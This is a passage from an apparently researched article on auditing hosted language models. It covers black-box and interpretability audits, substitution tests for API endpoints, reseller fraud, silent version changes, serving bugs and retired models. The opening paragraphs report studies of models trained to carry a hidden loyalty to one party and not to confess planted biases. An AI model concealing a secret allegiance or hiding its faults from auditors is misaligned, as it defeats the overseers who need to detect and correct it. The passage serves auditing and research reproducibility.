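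Narrower faults are harder to find with black-box techniques. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to secretly serve a particular party's interests. Auditors using black-box techniques could not reliably detect the loyalty without knowing whom the models served, and learning this improved detection only modestly. An auditor who doesn't know which name to mention has too many possible inputs to test, which is the problem Casper and colleagues described.

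### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults give researchers a known answer, but they may be unusually easy to see in a model's activations, because training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces there that have nothing to do with how the fault works. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations, and the tools that read internals looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. To correct this, they added ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret.

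Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The *AuditBench* models were trained not to confess, and a model whose fault arose by accident might not have had that training. Scores on such benchmarks partly depend on how often the builders' methods happen to make a model state its bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and asked an AI agent to recover them. The agent's success with black-box tools correlated closely (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias.

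Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave ordinary prompts to open-weight models without planting anything, looked for odd responses, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

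They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some runs also gave it one of three tools for reading activations:

- an SAE with labelled features
- a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools improved some answers but misled the predictor about as often. Their output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the odd behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder stated such a link for only 0.6% of the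 edits that mattered. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists getting exceptional gains from internals for auditing agents as an open challenge.

Karvonen and colleagues contrast this result with auditing games, where the same kinds of tool had helped. The faults in this experiment were natural, but the task also differed. The predictor was given the conversation and a specific edit to judge, while an auditor in a game has to discover what is wrong. The experiment therefore cannot show whether internals would help someone find a natural fault that nobody suspects. It also excluded steering, because a predictor that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment itself. An outsider with ordinary chat access can already run it by editing the prompt and comparing enough replies.

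## Tests for whether an interface serves the model it names

Comparing the replies to an original and an edited prompt is informative only if the same model wrote both. Researchers have developed statistical tests that use a reply's text to check whether the named model wrote it.

Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model answers prompt *x* with text *y*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the endpoint does. Model substitution means that the two distributions differ:

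$$Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x) \quad \text{for some } x, y$$

The definition covers a vendor that serves a cheaper model under the advertised name, and one that serves the right model after extra training or with its weights rounded to fewer bits. It applies whatever the vendor's motive. Taken literally, it is too broad, because two honest hosts of the same model rarely produce exactly the same output distribution.

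### Comparing two sets of replies

Outsiders can't see *P* or *Q*, but they can draw samples from both if they have a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this into a two-sample test:

1. The researcher sends the same prompts, several times each, to the endpoint and to the trusted copy.
2. For each prompt, they measure how similar the replies are within each set and between the two sets.
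3. They shuffle the replies between the sets many times to learn how large a difference chance alone produces.
4. If fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, they conclude that the endpoint serves something else.

The measure of similarity that worked best simply counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The distance between the sets, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

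$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where the three terms are the average number of matches between two replies from the trusted copy, between two from the endpoint, and between one of each.

Suppose a prompt asks for a drink and a snack, and each source answers four times:

| Trusted copy | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| tea, cake | coffee, cake |
| tea, cake | coffee, cake |
| tea, cake | coffee, cake |
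| tea, toast | coffee, toast |

Two replies from the same source match in 1.5 positions on average, and two from different sources match in 0.625. The distance is therefore 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four, and only the real division and its mirror image give a distance this large. If the models were identical, the chance of this result would be 2 in 70, or 2.9%, so the researcher rejects the endpoint. If one "coffee, cake" reply had been "tea, cake", the distance would have been 0.75. Ten of the 70 divisions give a distance at least that large, so the chance would have been 14% and the researcher would not have rejected the endpoint.

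Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked models to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and collected ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt. They measured the test's power, the chance that it flags an endpoint that differs. The median power was 77.4% against versions of Llama and Mistral models with rounded weights or a hidden watermark in the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected most swaps between different models every time, but it detected a swap between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

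The test also detected small amounts of extra training. After 42 training steps on computer code, Llama 3 8B already differed detectably from the original on the Wikipedia prompts, which are unrelated to code. A vendor that retrains a model for one purpose may therefore find it hard to avoid changing how the model responds to unrelated prompts.

When Gao and colleagues applied the test to commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints. The outputs of one company's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts whose endpoints all passed. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be cost-cutting, a watermark or a bug.

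### Why honest endpoints differ

Some differences come from how the vendor's software picks each token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. If only two tokens are possible and one has a 90% chance at the standard temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that chance to nearly 99%. Vendors may also cut off unlikely tokens, penalise words the model has already used, or add a default system prompt, and they often document none of this.

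The software that runs a model can also affect its accuracy. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on the same chip with the same prompts, changing only the serving program. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B answered 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular alternative.

Much of that gap came from two defaults that users rarely know about. Ollama penalised repeated words, which is harmful when a model has to reason through a sum. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt, even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected for such defaults. For example, turning off Ollama's reuse of earlier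 computations changed the same model's score on a science test by seven questions out of 198.

The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds, so a researcher's result depends slightly on how busy the server is.

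Exact repetition can fail even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may change too.

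Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the size of the group no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a batch of requests to a smaller model. An outside researcher can't make this change on a vendor's server. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that temperature-zero output also changes with the type and number of chips. Using 32-bit numbers throughout greatly reduces this variation.

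Rounding affects activations before it affects any text. Pape and colleagues compared activations layer by layer and found small errors that accumulated, rather than a single faulty layer. A feature whose strength is close to zero could therefore appear in one run and vanish in the next without anyone being at fault. Steering at a strength of zero should reproduce the unsteered reply, but rounding can make an honest service fail that check, so researchers need to know how much two unsteered replies differ before they interpret a mismatch.

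For hosted models, Pape and colleagues advise researchers to record the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting and any version code returned with the response, and to treat the result as specific to that date.

### Allowing for honest variation

An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference setup will accuse some honest vendors. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead define honesty by a whole set *C* of legitimate configurations. The hypothesis to reject is

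$$H_0:\ Q = P_c \quad \text{for some } c \in C$$

where *P<sub>c</sub>* is the claimed model under configuration *c*. Their set contained 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, cut-offs, system prompts and levels of precision. Making the set larger protects honest vendors but also gives dishonest ones more room.

They aim at partial substitution, in which a vendor sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Honest settings tend to shift all of an endpoint's replies together, whereas partial substitution adds a few replies that look odd next to the rest. To find them, the auditor runs each reply through a local copy of the claimed model and computes

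$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. *H<sub>t</sub>* and σ<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> are the mean and variance of the surprisal the model would produce at that position.

Suppose a model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10% at every position. A genuine 30-token reply should then contain about three of the unlikely tokens, which gives *z* = 0. Eight unlikely tokens would give a *z* just over 3, which would rarely happen by chance.

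The auditor then finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift caused by honest settings. Finally, the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many. The limit, between five and eight replies out of 200, came from local simulations of every configuration in *C*.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. They collected 143,955 responses, including those from the substitute models. No endpoint's false-alarm rate exceeded 0.069. The next table gives the test's power when 10% of 200 replies came from a substitute.

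| Claimed model | Substitute | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
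| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Statistical power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took up to eight minutes on one chip.

All three failures involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. For long replies from the developer's own platform, statistical power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic replaced. The same model was fairly easy to detect on another host, so the way a company serves a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it chooses. This is a problem for researchers because a study of one version of a model is worth little if some of the replies came from the previous version.

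The low false-alarm rate also assumes that the 26 endpoints classed as honest were in fact honest. Mei and colleagues classed them using their documentation and a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. If one had been quietly mixing in the previous release, the test would probably have passed it, and the pass would have been counted as a success.

The audit's results depend heavily on the choice of configurations. Qwen's developer appears to apply a penalty for repeated words on its own endpoint. When Mei and colleagues left penalties out of the set of configurations, the audit wrongly flagged that endpoint 27% of the time on short replies. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones. But endpoints with weights rounded to 4 bits nearly always passed on short replies, so a pass doesn't establish numerical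 precision, which matters to anyone comparing activations.

With 200 requests, short replies and the same allowance for honest settings, two other tests never detected 10% substitution. One was Gao and colleagues' test. The other, proposed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), ranks each reply among replies that a genuine local copy gives to the same prompt. The ranks should be evenly spread if the endpoint serves the same model. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, which may have weakened them, but a run closer to Gao and colleagues' design also detected nothing, even with 25% of the traffic replaced. The 77.4% figure applies to endpoints that alter every reply, judged against a single reference.

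### Diluted traffic

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, study the same problem without a local copy of the model. If a gateway sends a fraction ε of requests to a substitute *R*, its replies follow the mixture

$$Q_\varepsilon = (1 - \varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$$

Their method, IRIS, asks the endpoint for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits, so a classifier trained on strings from known models can pick out strings that would be unusual for the advertised one. If a substitute's replies stand out in this way with probability *q*, the number of requests needed for a chance 1 − δ of seeing at least one is

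$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q} \right\rceil$$

If 10% of traffic is diverted and half of the diverted replies stand out (*q* = 0.5), 60 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. Halving the diverted share doubles the number of requests needed. In tests on 17 commercial and open models, detection typically took about 64 requests when 5% of traffic was diverted, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Both the 60-request figure and the doubling assume that genuine replies almost never stand out. Otherwise, the number of requests grows with the inverse square of the diverted share, so halving the share quadruples it.

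The method can also estimate how much traffic the gateway diverts. Suppose 2% of the genuine model's replies and 50% of the substitute's look unusual, and the auditor finds that 16.4% of all replies do. The diverted share is then (0.164 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or 30%.

In the version meant for practical use, with 80 requests and 30% dilution, average power was 0.85 and the false-positive rate was 0.017. This average covers 218 of 272 model pairs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin left out the other 54, many of them pairs of closely related models, because the strings did not separate them well enough. So a vendor that swaps in a closely related model would often go undetected by this method as well.

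IRIS needs a trusted endpoint as its reference. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin used it to compare companies serving the same open-weight model, it distinguished the companies in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to real differences in precision and serving code. The method is impressively sensitive, but an auditor who used one of those companies as the reference could easily accuse another of serving the wrong weights when it was serving the right ones.

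### Reasoning summaries as the only evidence

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the summaries that vendors show in place of raw reasoning as its only evidence at the time of the audit. Its method, SUMMARK, works for closed models in principle, but the vendor has to cooperate beforehand.

During the setup, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list containing about 30% of its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use words from its list more often. Later, the auditor counts the listed words in a published summary and compares the count with what genuine summaries of that length contain:

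$$Z = \frac{C - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*C* is the count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries. A summary from another model should score too low.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this on four small open-weight models, with thresholds that wrongly rejected 1% of genuine summaries. The method caught 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and all of them on code. Shuffling sentences or deleting words made little difference. Translating the mathematics summaries into a second language and back cut the average detection rate to 79%. The method did worse against a substitute trained to imitate genuine summaries, and in the worst case the auditor accepted 63% of its summaries.

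Even a perfect score would apply only to the summary. As Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the vendor could have the named model write the summary and another model write the answer. Similarly, if separate programs produce an answer and a feature display, verifying one would not verify the other.

### Vendors that try to pass

The tests above differ in how easily a vendor could recognise them. A request for a string of random digits is unusual, and a vendor that spots it can send it to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid such patterns, and Mei and colleagues also use ordinary prompts, with one reply to each. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that a vendor can also train a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests, which works even if the vendor can't spot the auditor.

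Ordinary prompts can miss changes that a vendor makes only on certain topics. The calculations for diluted traffic don't cover this case, because they assume that the vendor picks requests to divert at random. Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 were expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor who sent 200 typical requests would have had about a 6% chance of triggering them at least once. An auditor who suspects a change like this has to ask about the topic in question.

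### The need for a trusted copy

Every test here compares the endpoint with something the auditor already trusts. For an open-weight model, that can be a copy on the auditor's own hardware. Mei and colleagues' method needs the weights because it uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary. When they used only the 20 most probable tokens, roughly the number many APIs reveal, its power to detect 10% substitution in long Qwen replies fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

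For a closed model, the only reference is the vendor's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares unofficial resellers with the official API, and warns that passing does not guarantee that the model is served faithfully. This comparison can expose a reseller, but not the company that built the model, whose service passes by definition. Researchers can still save a vendor's replies and compare them with later ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. That would show whether the service had changed since the first sample, but not whether that sample came from the named model.

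Matching text also doesn't test the internals that an interface reports. For example, someone who doubted Ember could have compared its unsteered replies with those of a local Llama 3.3 70B. A match would have been evidence that Ember was running that model, but not that any of the feature values it reported were correct.

Steering is a partial exception, because its effects appear in the text. With Llama's public weights and SAE, a researcher could have steered a local copy along the same direction at many strengths and tested which strength, if any, produced replies like Ember's. A match would have given a good estimate of the conversion factor that Goodfire's announcements left out, though it would not prove that Ember had edited the activations in that way, since a different intervention might produce similar text. The test would have required only ordinary access to the service while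 it was running.

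## Changes, faults and retirements in live model services

Several groups have run tests like these on paid services that researchers use in published work. They found resellers whose replies did not match the advertised model, and established hosts that changed a model without changing its name. The tests covered only text and token probabilities, but feature values and steered replies depend on the same servers, so an unannounced change could affect those too.

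### Resold access

Some researchers cannot buy access to a model from the company that built it, because the price is too high or the company does not sell in their country. Many turn to unofficial resellers, which *Real Money, Fake Models* calls shadow APIs. The study searched code released with research papers and found 17 such services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

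The team then audited eight models at each of three popular services. A program called LLMmap sent each of the 24 endpoints a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. When the team tested LLMmap on its own endpoints, the program wrongly flagged a correctly labeled one 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 correctly labeled endpoints on average.

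Only some of the eleven failures look like cheating. In four, the closest match was a small open-weight model from another company, such as GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5, which would save the reseller a lot of money. But in four others, the closest match was larger or newer than the advertised model, including GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. In the remaining three, the advertised model and the closest match were both from the DeepSeek family.

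Even the GLM matches are doubtful. The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official service on a hard mathematics competition, and a model that small should have done far worse. LLMmap can only match endpoints to models in its database, so any substitute may have been a different model.

Endpoints that passed could also give misleading results. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% on the official API. The team suspects that the resellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. With one method of bypassing safety training, the official Gemini scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the same resold versions scored about 0.67, so a researcher using a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was.

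Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on replies from official APIs and applied them to ten commercial gateways. The classifiers recognised 97% of the official GPT-5 replies. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, they recognised between 13% and 97% of replies, with four gateways above 90%. The study also ran 25-turn conversations in which the model had to recall facts from earlier turns. At turn 24, the official GPT-4o succeeded in all five conversations, while one gateway's GPT-4o succeeded in one. That gateway may have switched models or quietly dropped the start of the conversation.

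*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026), the most recent survey, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It used 25 questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, and asked each one five times. Nine resellers gave significantly fewer correct answers than the official API for at least one model. These nine included seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices and two of the other ten, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

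The test can miss partial substitution. In simulations with the substitute hardest to tell from Astra, it detected 4% of cases when a quarter of the replies came from the substitute and 78% when half did. It can also flag a reseller that serves the right model with extra instructions. For one identical request, the official API counted 36 input tokens and two resellers counted 4,416. Either a hidden system prompt of more than 4,000 tokens or false accounting would explain the difference.

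None of these percentages measures how common substitution is across the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* chose well-known services, and Wu and colleagues mostly selected services with English websites that took card payments. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a study that covered 428 resellers.

A single check also goes out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven had gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes were small gaps crossing the threshold, but one reseller that had matched the official Astra now fell 25 percentage points short. Some of its replies stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others answered the same question correctly. One would expect this if part of the traffic had started going to an older model. A researcher who checked that reseller only before starting a study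 would have missed the change.

### Changes under the same name

Official services change as well. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Ordinary randomness is unlikely to explain so large a drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that the same version's second answer differed from its first only 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

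The result shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it lost an ability. A model that starts giving the same answer to every question will score about 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, even if it could still do the arithmetic with a different prompt. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found more formatting mistakes in GPT-4's code in June, but badly formatted code can contain a correct program. They point to a decline in following instructions as a common factor. This distinction matters for judging whether GPT-4 got worse, but it doesn't help someone trying to reproduce a result from March, because the old prompts no longer produce the old answers.

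Those two versions were openly different. Researchers run a greater risk when they use a model name that the vendor can point to a new version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

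To find out how often endpoints change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 of them for over four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely first tokens. These wobble slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting shifts far outside the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at a rate λ, the chance that a study of length *t* runs into at least one is

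$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

For a six-month study on one endpoint, that gives 35%.

This is only a rough guide, because hosts differed widely. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints, although with so little data its true rate could be as high as 0.4. The threshold was also strict enough to miss small changes, but some of the changes detected may have been harmless. In one, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a minor software update.

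Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which shows that a hosted copy can change even though the published weights stay the same. This doesn't show that hosts treat open-weight models worse, because most of the endpoints served such models. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

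A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026), detects changes without needing probabilities. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied, so that a tiny change in the weights is enough to make the model output the same one every time. Over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the earlier rate, but the endpoints were cheap ones and the period was short.

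One of the eight matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January 2026, Together redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Anyone who read the changelog would have known about the switch, but an unattended script would have kept running and recorded the new model's replies under the old name.

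### Faults in serving

Vendors also change their models' output by accident. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that a bug had lowered the quality of responses to "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and that the effect had grown in the last week. A second bug had affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Willison (2025), who quoted the announcement, noted that earlier faults had affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic later added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

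A fault like this barely changes an average, but it can ruin a study of rare behaviour. Suppose a researcher collected 1,000 replies from Sonnet 4 that August and found ten that were incoherent. A bug affecting 1% of requests could account for all ten. The researcher can use the published dates to identify which runs to distrust, but may not be able to tell from the replies alone whether a server fault or a trait of the model caused the incoherence.

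The same goes for mistakes in the instructions a vendor adds. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Researchers who used Grok on X during these incidents were studying the altered instructions along with the model. The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex requests and the hidden limits planned for Claude Fable 5 in 2026 were deliberate, but they create the same problem for anyone who attributes a reply to the named model.

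### Withdrawn functions

A vendor can keep a model running and still remove a function that researchers need. The clearest case is token probabilities, which many APIs report only for the few most likely tokens. Some APIs also let users add a bias to a token's score before the software picks the next token, for instance to discourage a particular word. Researchers can learn far more by using these two functions together than by using either alone.

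The model gives every possible next token a raw score *z*, and the probabilities follow from the scores. A user can add a bias *B* to token *i* that is large enough to bring it into the reported list next to some reference token *r*. The original difference between their scores is then

$$z_i - z_r = \log p'_i - \log p'_r - B$$

where *p*′ stands for the reported probabilities. If a bias of 20 leaves "zebra" 5 below the reference token on the logarithmic scale, then it was 25 below without the bias. By repeating this for each token, an outsider can recover the full list of relative scores. The model calculates that list from a much shorter list of activations, so someone who collects enough score lists can work out how long the shorter one is, which gives the width of the model. Researchers have also used token probabilities to recover part of a model's weights.

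Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that several major providers removed or restricted the bias function after researchers published attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable response to a real leak. Removing token probabilities would hurt outsiders much more, because they are by far the cheapest way to notice that a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks cost $0.14 a year with their method and $146 with Gao and colleagues' comparison of replies. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed returned no token probabilities, and Anthropic was one of the four. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 hosts, Chauvin and colleagues got token probabilities from 164 of 710 working endpoints.

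Interfaces can also become more restrictive for no obvious security reason. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output, while the monitoring method needs only one. Chauvin and colleagues could date the change to the hour because their own queries started to fail. OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests, but anyone monitoring through OpenRouter had to pay for longer replies or move their monitor elsewhere.

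Reasoning that users cannot see or switch off can also interfere with outside tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* could not monitor two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service because the models reasoned before answering and the service did not return that text, so the first token was not visible. Wu and colleagues wanted to compare models through the official APIs with reasoning switched off, but Astra rejected the setting and Opus 5 reasoned anyway.

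### When the model is gone

Whole services also disappear, as Ember did. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time *Real Money, Fake Models* went to press. Researchers can lose access even while a service stays open. One reseller in Wu and colleagues' survey disabled three of the researchers' account keys after the model refused a question on safety grounds. The reseller's reasons are unknown, but a safety researcher may need to send hundreds of questions that a model refuses.

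How much a study loses when a vendor retires its model depends on what the researcher saved and whether the weights are public. A hypothetical 2025 study used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on Together to test whether the model accepts false claims more readily from users who say they are experts. Of 200 false claims, the model accepted 120 when the user claimed expertise and 80 when the user did not. The researcher saved every prompt and reply, with the settings and dates.

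Anyone who has the log can recount the replies, apply a stricter definition of "accepted", and redo the statistics. The difference is 20 percentage points. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 30 points. With the full log, a reader can do better and compare the two replies to each claim, which the published percentages alone would not allow.

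The old model name now redirects to Ministral, so rerunning the original script would test the wrong model. If Ministral treats experts like everyone else, the result will look like a failed replication. A sceptic would do better to download Mistral's weights and use the local copy to test whether the saved replies plausibly came from that model, try new claims, and look for features that drive the effect. As with Ember, they can't recover the host's exact set-up, so differences in set-up might explain any difference in results.

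Had the researcher used a closed model that the vendor later withdrew, much less would be possible:

| Question | Public weights | Withdrawn closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Are the reported numbers right? | Recount the log | Recount the log |
| Did the named model write the replies? | Compare them with a local copy's | Compare them with other saved replies, if any exist |
| Does the effect hold for new claims? | Run them locally | Impossible without the vendor |
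| Does a particular feature drive it? | Steer a local copy | Impossible without the vendor |
| Did the host's settings cause it? | Try likely settings locally | Impossible without the vendor |

Feature values saved from a closed model would be less useful than saved replies, because readers can still judge a reply but cannot recompute a feature value.

Researchers can collect evidence of how a service behaves only while it is still running. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends repeating a few fixed test questions every day or every few thousand requests, and publishing the raw replies with the results. In the Mistral study, this could have shown whether the endpoint changed partway through. For a closed model, the published replies would also give later readers something to compare against.

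## Lessons from disputes over social media data

People who study social media have depended on companies for their evidence far longer than people who study AI models. Facebook, Twitter and TikTok have all offered outsiders some form of research access, but each delivered late, supplied faulty data or later withdrew free access. Outsiders found several of the faults by comparing the company's data with other sources, such as a public report or users' own records.

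### Two collaborations with Facebook

Facebook and a group of academics announced Social Science One in April 2018, weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The company promised researchers data on the links people shared, to help them study Facebook's effect on elections. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook gave up any right to approve papers before publication.

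Those terms protected researchers from censorship but didn't oblige Facebook to deliver anything by a fixed date. Godinot and colleagues list the project among cases where a company repeatedly delayed promised access. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to pull out, and Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links, and Facebook added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out what any individual had done.

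In September 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its US users, the ones whose political leanings it could not infer from their activity. Researchers had understood that it covered everyone. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the numbers did not match a public report on popular posts that Facebook had released a month earlier. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

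The omission was a much worse problem than the noise. Random noise largely cancels out when a researcher averages over many links, but the error from missing people stays the same however large the dataset is:

$$\bar y_{\text{in}} - \bar y = (1 - f)\,(\bar y_{\text{in}} - \bar y_{\text{out}})$$

Here *f* is the share of users in the data, and the three averages are for the included users, all users and the omitted users. Suppose included users clicked on 12 political links a month on average and omitted users clicked on 2. If half of all users are omitted, the average in the dataset is 12 when the true average is 7.

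The data left out people whom Facebook's records classed as neither liberal nor conservative, which cast doubt on findings about Americans in general. Comparisons between liberal and conservative users may still have been valid, because the missing people belonged to neither group. Readers could not tell which published papers were in doubt until they learned who was missing.

The second collaboration had stronger safeguards. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) recruited 17 outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US election. The academics registered their hypotheses in advance, took no pay from the company and had the final say over the papers. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds, but its staff handled the raw data. The first four papers appeared in July 2023.

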